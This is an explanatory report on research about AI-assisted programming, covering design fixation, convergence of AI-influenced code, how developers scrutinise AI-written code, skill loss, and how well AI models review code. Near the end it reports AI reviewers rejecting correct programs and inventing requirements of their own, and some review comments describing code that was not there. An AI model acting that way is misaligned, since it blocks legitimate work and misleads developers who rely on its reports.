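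Fixation is staying with an initial solution and failing to consider different ones. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017) describes the classic demonstration, by David Jansson and Steven Smith in 1991. Student designers, working alone, sketched ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, such as features that contradicted the brief. These students tended to repeat the pictured features, including the flaws, even when they were told not to. They produced about as many designs as the other students, so counting designs would not have revealed the fixation.

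Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Apparent fixation sometimes depended on how familiar people already were with that kind of product. Warnings eliminated fixation in some experiments but not in others.

Programmers recognised the problem long before AI assistants existed. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso quote a 1979 article on the psychology of programming, in which Tracz wrote that the mind "fails to see the shortest solution" after settling on one approach. They define fixation as a restricted search caused by an unconscious bias, and leave open whether it does harm. Sticking with a familiar approach saves effort, and that approach may be good.

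Fixation is unconscious, unlike satisficing, in which a person decides that an option is good enough. A developer who thinks of dated entries but decides that a running total will do is satisficing. She is showing fixation if dated entries never occur to her because the running total is already on her screen. She merges the same code in either case, so researchers can't tell from the code alone whether she was satisficing or fixated.

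### Does AI help people escape an example?

An AI model could reduce fixation by supplying ideas that a person would not have had. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 60 people who had some experience of visual design. They had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could. All saw an example with 14 distinctive features. A third had no further help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

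Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that a typical sketch shared roughly a quarter of the example's features when people had no help, and about a third when they used Midjourney. The Midjourney group probably also produced fewer and less varied sketches, though the evidence for this is weaker. Some participants avoided copying the example but copied the AI's pictures instead, which the researchers call "fixation displacement".

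Image search had almost the same effect on copying as Midjourney, so the cause may be looking at pictures rather than using AI. Writing prompts also left the Midjourney group with less of their 20 minutes for sketching, and they did not sketch more slowly once the researchers allowed for this. The experiment used a 2023 image generator and a task with no right answer, so it is only indirect evidence about code.

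Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, ran a closer test with 20 students, most of them postgraduates, who each completed four Python tasks. The students could use GitHub Copilot with GPT-4.1 for two tasks and had no outside help, not even a web search, for the other two. Each pair contained an algorithm task with limits on time or memory and a system design task, such as planning a calendar application.

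| Result | Without AI | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions rated fully correct, of 40 | 18 | 32 |
| Solutions that ran without errors, of 40 | 19 | 35 |
| Total working time, minutes | 703 | 566 |
| Distinct ideas, algorithm tasks | 9 | 6 |
| Distinct ideas, system design tasks | 11 | 13 |

The students did much better with Copilot, but they spent less time generating ideas. Seven of them compared several algorithms when working alone. Four students, including three of those seven, gave Copilot the entire problem at some point. One participant described the temptation: "I could just stop thinking at any moment."

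The differences in the number of distinct ideas could be due to chance. To measure how alike the solutions were, the researchers used a model that represents programs as points, with similar approaches close together. They left out incorrect solutions, which would have looked different just because they were wrong. On algorithm tasks, the average distance between solutions to the same question was 44.9% smaller with Copilot. On system design tasks, the researchers found no such reduction.

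Convergence on an algorithm task may be harmless, since a well-studied problem often has one or two best answers. The result also comes from only two questions, because the others had too few comparable solutions. The finding on system design is more relevant to the loyalty points and is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns how much the students differed from one another. Their designs could all differ even if each student considered only one.

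### What developers leave to the model

Data from a much larger group suggest that AI makes code more alike mainly in details that developers don't specify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Many submissions set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

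The wording of the code also became more alike, especially variable names and the routine steps for loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge, and neither did the overall approach, which Burtch measured with the same kind of model that Saghi and colleagues used. The pattern held among people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain it.

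Burtch thinks contestants choose their own algorithm but leave the seed to the assistant, so algorithms stay varied while delegated choices drift towards the model's defaults. A developer who asks for "one point per dollar" has left the assistant to choose between a running total and dated entries, probably without noticing that there was a choice. Burtch expects approaches to converge too when people care only that a problem is solved, not how.

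Kaggle may encourage variety more than most settings, because a contestant gains nothing by submitting what everyone else submits. Even there, contests with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording. Students completing an assignment have the opposite incentives. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories* reports that over 80% of students in a 2026 study of programming education reused AI-generated code with little or no change, and their solutions were very similar. The assignment came with a partly written program and explicit requirements, so the solutions would have been fairly similar even without AI.

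### Fixation among developers at work

The studies of variety compare finished programs, but fixation happens while someone is working. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professional developers each work for an hour on their own projects, thinking aloud and using whichever AI tools they liked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or writing a prompt. With a psychologist, they sorted 90 known biases into 15 categories, then judged which categories, if any, applied to each action.

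They coded 983 actions (48.8%) as biased. Of the 808 actions that involved AI, they coded 456 (56.4%) as biased, compared with 44% of the 1,205 actions without AI, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved AI, which was 46%.

The researchers also recorded reversals, meaning actions that the developer later undid, redid or discarded. Developers reversed 33 of the 76 AI-related actions coded as fixation, or 43.4%, the highest rate among the common categories. "Instant gratification", which covers choosing a quick result despite later drawbacks, had more reversals, with 46 among 156 actions. The reversal rate was 29.8% for biased AI-related actions and 29.5% for all AI-related actions, so being coded as biased barely predicted whether a developer would later reverse an action, although being coded as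 fixation did.

Even the result for fixation is tentative, because the researchers compared many categories and the 76 actions came from only seven people. A single episode can add several reversals to the count. For example, one of these developers copied file-reading code from ChatGPT, got an error and blamed the programming environment. She ran duplicates of the same code repeatedly before noticing that the file's location was wrong.

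Fixation on a design also differs from the failure in the loyalty-points example. That developer was stuck on a wrong explanation for an error, but she could tell something was wrong because the error kept appearing. A developer who accepts a running total sees no error and reverses nothing. Someone who tries two designs and discards one, however, has made a reversal. Counting reversals can therefore miss fixation on a design and penalise developers for considering alternatives.

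Researchers who code behaviour in this way can show what kinds of mistake occur and roughly which are common. They can't observe a bias directly, so they infer it from what people do and say. Zhou and colleagues settled the labels by discussion, and another team might classify the same behaviour differently. They coded biases and reversals from the same recordings, so knowing that an action had failed could have made them more likely to call it biased. Some of what they counted as bias is also harmless, such as thanking a chatbot, which they labelled "humanization".

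The 48.8% figure therefore does not mean that developers were wrong half the time, and it is hard to interpret without a comparison. In a 2020 study of programmers working without AI, Chattopadhyay and colleagues coded 45.7% of actions as biased. Zhou and colleagues got 47.1% when they applied the same older categories to their own recordings. Reversals were less common with AI, at 25% compared with 52.9%. The two studies involved different people and tasks, so AI may not explain the drop. If the drop is real, developers may have made fewer mistakes or accepted more of them.

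### How much of the first draft survives

Developers do not keep everything a model gives them. *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (Sabouri, Eibl et al., 2025) surveyed 29 developers and observed ten at work. The developers often changed their minds about whether to trust a suggestion and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users committed 59.4% of the code that agents produced. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, in which people leave nearly all the coding to the agent.

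These figures are evidence that developers don't accept whatever code the AI writes, but weaker evidence that they consider other designs. The developer at the shop could rewrite half the lines of the loyalty-points code, with clearer names and better error messages, and still keep the running total. The lost code in the *SWE-chat* figures also includes some that the agent replaced itself, without the user rejecting anything.

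Code that reaches the shared codebase tends to last. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed agent-written code after it was merged into open-source projects. With each pull request weighted equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to be changed at any given time. This could be because the code was good or because nobody had questioned it yet. Such comparisons can also reverse from one project to another. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes one project in which people or agents later changed 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the human-written lines. In another project, the figures were 73% and 1%.

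The order in which people work may matter more than how many lines they keep. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, developers often had the AI implement something first and then refined the architecture based on its output. This gives them a second chance to think about design, with working code to learn from, but they also start thinking about design with one solution already in view, like the students who saw a picture of a coffee cup.

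### Whether people question polished output

When a draft looks finished, people may be less likely to ask whether it should have been done differently. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in January 2026. About an eighth of them produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool. People gave more direction in those conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

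The gap in identifying missing context is the most relevant to design, since the shop's developer needed to tell the model, or ask the managers, whether points might expire. Anthropic acknowledges that polish is only one possible explanation. Facts may matter less in designing a web page than in answering a legal question, and people may test code outside the conversation. In a follow-up, Anthropic questioned 129 people from its training courses and found that they usually checked Claude's work against something external, which supports the last possibility. However, running the loyalty-points code would not have revealed its design problem.

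In the same data, people built on earlier exchanges to refine the work in 85.7% of conversations, rather than stopping at the first reply. The sample contained only conversations with several exchanges, which inflates this figure. The conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Refining a draft is different from asking for another design, but continuing the conversation gives people an opportunity to ask for one.

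### Whether cheap drafts widen the search

AI could also lead developers to consider more designs. When a prototype took two days to write, developers could seldom justify building three to compare. A model can now produce three in minutes, and the developer can run them all instead of imagining how they would behave. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) concludes that models make it practical to generate and compare many versions of a program. Using several versions together made the software more reliable, though how much more depended heavily on the specification and the programming language.

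How much a developer gains from a second draft depends on how different it is. Suppose she could rank every reasonable design for a task from worst to best, and the model picked one at random. On average, its draft would fall at the 50th percentile. The better of two independent drafts would average the 67th percentile, and the best of three the 75th. But if there is an 80% chance that the second draft repeats the first one's design, the better of the two averages only the 53rd percentile:

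0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 66.7 = 53.3

Asking the same model for "another version" may achieve little. Nogueira and colleagues found that requests for unconventional solutions hardly changed how often programs failed together. Specifying how the versions should differ should work better, as in "show me one design that keeps only a total and one that keeps the history." The developer then has to know which differences matter, or ask the model to list them before it writes any code.

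There is little evidence so far that developers use quick drafts in this way. In the experiment by Saghi and colleagues, students finished about a fifth sooner with Copilot but did not use the time saved to generate ideas. Nobody had asked them to compare designs, and a short exercise gives little reason to. Some did use the model to compare approaches. Students who came up with ideas themselves and had Copilot write or check the code produced more varied solutions than those who also left the thinking to it. But the students chose how to work, so the more inventive ones may have preferred to come up with their own ideas.

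Contestants on Kaggle could use AI to produce drafts with little effort, and they had a strong reason to explore alternatives. If they had used AI to search much more widely, their approaches might have become more varied, but Burtch found no significant change in either direction. However, the data include only published submissions, so a contestant who tried ten designs and published the best would look the same as one who published the first.

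## Whether developers check AI-written code less carefully

A developer who keeps a model's first draft may still check it closely. Many developers say they check AI-written code more closely than a colleague's, while other evidence suggests they accept it with little checking. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some measure how much people say they trust AI-written code, and others measure how they read it, what they accept or how many defects they find. For example, a developer can distrust code, spend longer reading it and still miss a bug.

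### What developers say

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, using matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. At the start of a review, 64.9% trusted the AI-written ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. Most of their other answers also suggested that they review AI-written pull requests more strictly.

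| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at first | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
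| Simulate complicated logic in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |

The respondents were less willing to rely on tests alone for AI-written code, which would help when the tests share the code's mistake. But not all the answers suggest closer reading. More people said their own reasoning justified approval, yet fewer said they simulate the code in their heads. They also chose about as many ways of checking AI-written code as human-written code (2.90 on average against 3.03). Because they answered about both kinds of code side by side, some may have given the answer that sounded responsible.

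Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026). It reported that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project. Sonar has an interest in presenting a gap between distrust and checking, and the wording of the questions may exaggerate it. A developer who trusts most AI-generated code and checks most of it is behaving consistently, but counts among both the 96% who lack full trust and the 52% who don't always check.

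Latif and colleagues asked their 116 respondents in Bangladesh how they read AI-generated code. Only 25.0% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. About half of those with eight or more years' experience said they read every line, compared with no more than 13% in any less experienced group.

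Reading every line before running the code is a demanding standard, since developers can often run code safely on their own machines and read it before merging. That may be partly why results were more reassuring in the LeadDev survey, which covered manual review before merging. The figures from Sonar and from Latif and colleagues also lack matching figures for human-written code. Many developers probably don't read every line of a colleague's work either, so low figures for AI-written code don't show that people check it less carefully than human-written code.

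### How they read it

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues recorded developers' eye movements and asked about their habits. They gave 32 practitioners from 20 organisations four Python files of about 77 lines each to review, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the original code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Seven passages carried the label for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without it.

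The researchers measured how long people's eyes rested on each passage and how far their eyes jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

The label made people look for longer at the more complex passages. It added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, on one 25-line passage, and about five seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15. It made no meaningful difference to how long people looked at the simplest passages. The length of their eye jumps did not change, so they did not scan the labelled code any more finely.

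Participants' accounts did not match these measurements well. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had spent longer on it. Of the 32 participants, 20 said the label had not changed their approach, yet they tended to give the labelled passages a brief extra look. If people misjudge how carefully they checked code in an hour-long session that has just ended, their survey answers about their general habits may also be unreliable.

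The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped, because the researchers planted faults in all four files but did not measure how many of those faults the participants found. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs, but that could be because people stare at a bug once they notice it.

Some of the extra time may also have come from reading the prompt rather than from distrust. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the tool had done what it was asked. This check is useful but wouldn't have caught the online shop's free-delivery bug, because that request left out the voucher rule.

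The label also changed what some people looked for. Participants with more trust in AI expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and consistency, while those with less trust focused on logic. Two equally careful reviewers could therefore notice different faults in the same labelled code.

### What they accept

A label can also change which code people choose. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed the responses of 93 who gave consent and passed enough attention checks. Participants compared two patches for each of four real security flaws and chose the better one. Language models had written both patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one and a language model the other, and let them change their choice.

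| Who supposedly wrote the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | Everyone who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 choices (6.3%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 choices (19.0%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

Participants were nearly three times as likely to abandon a patch when they believed a model had written it. The whole difference came from the students. The professionals showed no sign of being swayed by the AI label, but they made too few choices to establish that professionals in general would ignore it.

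Rejecting AI-written code is different from checking it. Both patches in each pair passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had confirmed by hand that each patch could fix the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. Students who switched because of the label had therefore not detected a broken patch. Some said they simply trusted people more. A reviewer who behaved this way at work might reject good AI-written code and still miss faults in the code she accepted.

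The label made no detectable difference in a larger experiment at Microsoft, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 447 engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each reviewer, they randomly varied whether the author was described as junior or senior and whether the author was said to have used AI. Disclosing AI use did not measurably change how the engineers rated the code or its author, or how many comments they left. But the engineers gave the same code lower ratings when its author was described as junior, so the experiment could detect the effect of a label.

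Some of the engineers may have missed the AI disclosure, which was in the message describing the change. At least a few noticed it, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 without it. The disclosure also described a person who had used AI, whereas the label in the eye-tracking experiment credited the code to the tool.

Familiarity with AI may also explain the result, since almost all of the engineers (97.8%) themselves used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who had not adopted AI tools accounted for that difference.

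The Microsoft engineers showed no label effect, but people can treat AI-assisted code and other code alike by giving both too little attention. Early in the experiment, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one.

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that developers check less carefully when they work with AI than with a human partner. In the study, 19 students at Saarland University spent 45 minutes adding features to a password manager, twelve of them in pairs and seven alone with GitHub Copilot. The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and noted how each one ended. In some the student came to understand the answer, but in others the student accepted it without fully understanding it, as in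 "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The second outcome was more than twice as common with Copilot as between people.

Sven Apel, one of the researchers, blames complacency, which he describes in Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) as "a tendency to assume the AI's output is probably good enough". This is close to satisficing, but the experiment also allows a simpler explanation. The version of Copilot the students used offered code but had no convenient way to answer questions. Students who didn't understand a suggestion could ask a human partner about it, but with Copilot they had to work it out, look it up or accept it.

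The researchers counted 336 episodes, but these came from only 13 sessions, so a few trusting students could have strongly influenced the result. They also did not report whether the code that students accepted without understanding it was wrong more often. Copilot sometimes helped people notice omissions, for example by suggesting a missing command to save changes to the database.

### Whether they find the defects

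Fewer studies have measured whether knowing that AI wrote the code helps people catch its mistakes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Some revisions were wrong, and the researchers varied whether the label named a human or an AI author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. By contrast, in a smaller laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it.

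These results are compatible if labels make developers check harder but checking harder only sometimes uncovers the fault. Asking people to look for mistakes is not enough either. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions missed about half of the incorrect ones, even though finding them was their only task.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) reports a well-known experiment in which 47 people wrote code for security-related tasks rather than reviewing it. Those with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer security holes.

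Two other experiments from the period did not find the same harm. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and found that AI assistance raised the rate of serious security bugs by no more than 10%. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2024), Asare and colleagues gave 25 people an easier and a harder problem. Access to Copilot made no difference to security on the easier problem and was associated with more secure solutions on the harder one. All three experiments were small and used models that are now several generations old. The link that Perry and colleagues found between misplaced confidence and insecure code is still a reason for concern, but their experiment is poor evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is today.

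### Why wary developers may still check too little

Developers can be warier of AI-written code than of a colleague's and still check it poorly. Participants in an experiment have time set aside to read a short piece of code, and a label draws their attention to it, but the same developers may have dozens of changes waiting for review at work.

Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week to review 20 changes, all written by people, so she can spend 15 minutes on each. Her colleagues then start using agents, and she now receives ten human-written changes and 50 AI-written ones a week. If she spends 60% longer on each AI-written change than on each human-written one, matching the label's largest effect in the eye-tracking experiment, she has about five minutes and 20 seconds for each AI-written change and three minutes and 20 seconds for each human-written one. She still checks AI-written code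 more carefully than human-written code, but each AI-written change gets little more than a third of the time she used to spend on a colleague's change.

Habit could have a similar effect, because a label on nearly every change no longer marks anything unusual. The results from Microsoft and the Chinese company fit this idea, as does the behaviour of the professionals who compared security patches. However, these studies compared different people rather than following the same people over time, and people who already trust AI may be the first to adopt it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, respondents who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests showed only a slightly smaller gap in trust, and the evidence for that difference was weak. The label still affected the eye-tracking participants, who were also working professionals.

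Pressure at work can also lead developers to accept code they still doubt. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who accepted code he was unsure about because he had already paid for the tokens, and who planned to fix any bugs later. A survey respondent, by contrast, trusted the code too much and merged a change after a skim because the model's summary sounded so confident: "The confident tone did the reviewing for me."

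Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, heard similar accounts from students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 43 students spent a semester building web applications in teams and were free to use AI. Many did not know the programming tools the project required, and deadlines were tight. When a moderator asked one group what they did with AI output they couldn't check, one student answered, "I would try to keep going," another said, "Cross your fingers," and four others nodded.

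In the same study, students repeatedly denied that AI had made their architectural decisions. Yet one had used it to find out which files the server side of the program needed and what to put in them, which settles much of a small system's architecture. The researchers learned how far some students had stopped judging the AI's work only from the students' own descriptions, not from their answers to multiple-choice questions. Surveys of working developers that use only fixed answers could miss the same thing.

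### Whether relying on AI weakens the ability to check

A developer who checks code less may become worse at checking it. Developers have traditionally learned much of how to review code by writing and debugging it themselves.

The most widely cited evidence on reliance and critical thinking is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for, and for each one said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it took. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own. They also said their effort had shifted from producing work to verifying and integrating the AI's output.

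In this survey, people who were confident in an AI system reported scrutinising its work less. This would be sensible if the system were good at the task and over-reliance if it were not, but the researchers did not assess whether the AI's output was right, so we can't tell which it was. The survey is also not proof that AI erodes critical thinking, although people often take it as such, because the researchers did not measure anyone's ability or follow anyone over time.

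*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* adapted the same confidence questions for scientists who program. Across 527 accounts of specific tasks, respondents' confidence that they could evaluate the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. A scientist who had run the code once could therefore feel as sure of her judgment as one who had read it. Less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability above their own, while more experienced ones did the reverse. The people with the least experience to help them check the code may therefore be the most inclined to defer to the tool.

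Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, to test how using AI affects developers' skill. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone used Trio to build two small features, half of them with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All the engineers then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just used.

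The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was statistically significant and largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking a model's code. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which may be why they learned more.

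Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after a single session with an unfamiliar library. The experiment is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI without learning enough to check similar code, but it doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

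Latif and colleagues saw something similar when they watched 14 developers build an application with AI. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Job title and experience did not predict who succeeded. Two developers who had typed very little were just as quick, because their teams' standing instructions had made the agent organise the code in a way they already knew. Another also understood the code without writing it, having deliberately read the name of every function the AI generated.

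In the study by Cassee and colleagues, some students said that not understanding their code made them rely on AI even more. They had used AI to get started with unfamiliar tools and later ran into bugs in code they had never understood. Because they couldn't judge what was wrong, they often asked the AI for another fix instead of working out how the code worked. One student recalled making a change, getting a new error and not knowing whether the program was any closer to running correctly. Others stopped doing this once they had learned the technologies and had a basis for judging the AI's output.

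## How well AI reviews code, and the case for relying on it

If developers lack the time to check code well, or don't know the code well enough, requiring their approval may delay a change without making it much safer. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, concludes that teams should stop requiring human approval for most changes and have coding agents do the reviewing.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

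Monperrus is a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm who also worked on the N-version experiment with coding agents. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human reviewers are good at spotting surface problems but seldom catch deep errors in a program's logic.
2. Agents can do everything that review is for, at lower cost. They can find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge of the code and keep the team aware of changes.
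3. If agents write the code and people must still approve it, the queue for approval grows until people approve changes without real scrutiny.
4. For routine changes, human review therefore costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

He would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and any case an agent flags as uncertain.

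The evidence that people find few deep bugs is fairly good. Bacchelli and Bird found that only a small proportion of review comments at Microsoft concerned defects. Monperrus also cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, whose title says that code reviews "do not find bugs". They thought reviews were valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. In the checklist experiment with 67 outsourcing developers, no group found even 10% of the planted defects. However, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found about half when they worked alone on small programs.

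But if people review code mainly to share knowledge, an AI reviewer can't replace them just by finding bugs. Monperrus suggests that agents write explanations and summaries of each merged change. Those help only the people who read them, and a team has less reason to read about a change that nobody has to approve. He accepts that informal conversation between colleagues would suffer and recommends pair programming and mentoring instead, which would use up some of the time saved.

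The claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny has weaker support. Monperrus bases it on the 2015 paper, which long predates coding agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* mentions newer research that found reviewers becoming less vigilant. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings could be true, since the conversations don't include changes that people approved without comment.

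Monperrus relies largely on SWE-bench as evidence of what agents can do. SWE-bench is a set of real GitHub issues, and the best agents now resolve more than 80% of them. Each task includes a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice that there is one. The main papers he cites on AI review itself date from 2022 and 2023, so more recent tests are a better guide.

### How many problems AI reviewers find

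Some of the best evidence for AI review comes from the Linux kernel. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) tested the AI reviewer Sashiko on the changes that had introduced 1,000 recent bugs, which developers had since found and fixed. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs. Human reviewers had let all 1,000 through. A couple of months earlier, Sashiko had found just over 30%, so newer models and better instructions may have raised the rate since.

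The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* page calls this "in some sense" above the human level, but the comparison is unfair to people. The sample contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, so their score had to be zero. It excludes the bugs they caught before the code was merged, some of which Sashiko might have missed. The result is strong evidence that an AI reviewer can add to human review, but much weaker evidence that it can replace human reviewers.

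*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used a sample with the opposite bias, made up of problems that human reviewers had raised. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests, and another model judged whether their comments matched the human ones. DeepSeek V3 found the most of these problems, at 31%, followed closely by Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30% and GPT-4o found 22%. Some comments described code that wasn't there or got facts wrong, from 19% of GPT-4o's to 42% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

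This time people automatically scored 100%, because a problem counted only if a person had raised it. Many of those problems may not have been bugs, since reviewers often comment on other things. The models also had a single prompt and little of the surrounding code, while current agents can search a whole project. Even so, the two samples suggest that people and models find partly different problems, which is a reason to use both.

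The score also depends on the software built around the model. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. The model's F1 score was 11.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 25.1% in a tool designed for reviewing. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which publishes that tool, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation.

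AI reviewers can score low on a benchmark and still write useful comments. In *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Codex scored 20.1% and four agents together passed only 41.5% of the tests, yet 84% of the agents' comments were useful. The paper attributes the low scores to the agents looking at different things from those the benchmark tested, not to an inability to find real problems.

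### Models that reject correct code

An AI reviewer can also fail by rejecting code that works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen gave five models short Python programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. Every task had a correct and a buggy version, and the models could not run the code.

On one standard set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it was asked only for a verdict. When the prompt also asked it to explain any rejection and fix the code, it rejected 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose from 26% to 36%. The most common reason given for rejecting correct code was a supposed logic error, and in 14% of cases the model had added a requirement of its own. Jin and Chen concluded that asking for explanations and fixes biases models towards finding fault.

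*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Farrag also checked whether the programs labelled correct were in fact correct. In one of the three original problem sets, the code meant to verify the programs defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag applied stronger tests, removed the programs that failed, and added Java versions of some tasks. A further check against the written requirements found real defects in 79 programs that had passed as correct.

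| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, average | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, scored the same way | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after the stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after the check against requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Better models probably account for much of the drop between the top two rows, although the settings changed too. The later drops came mostly from correcting the answer key, because the models had often been right to reject a program. The final figures may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

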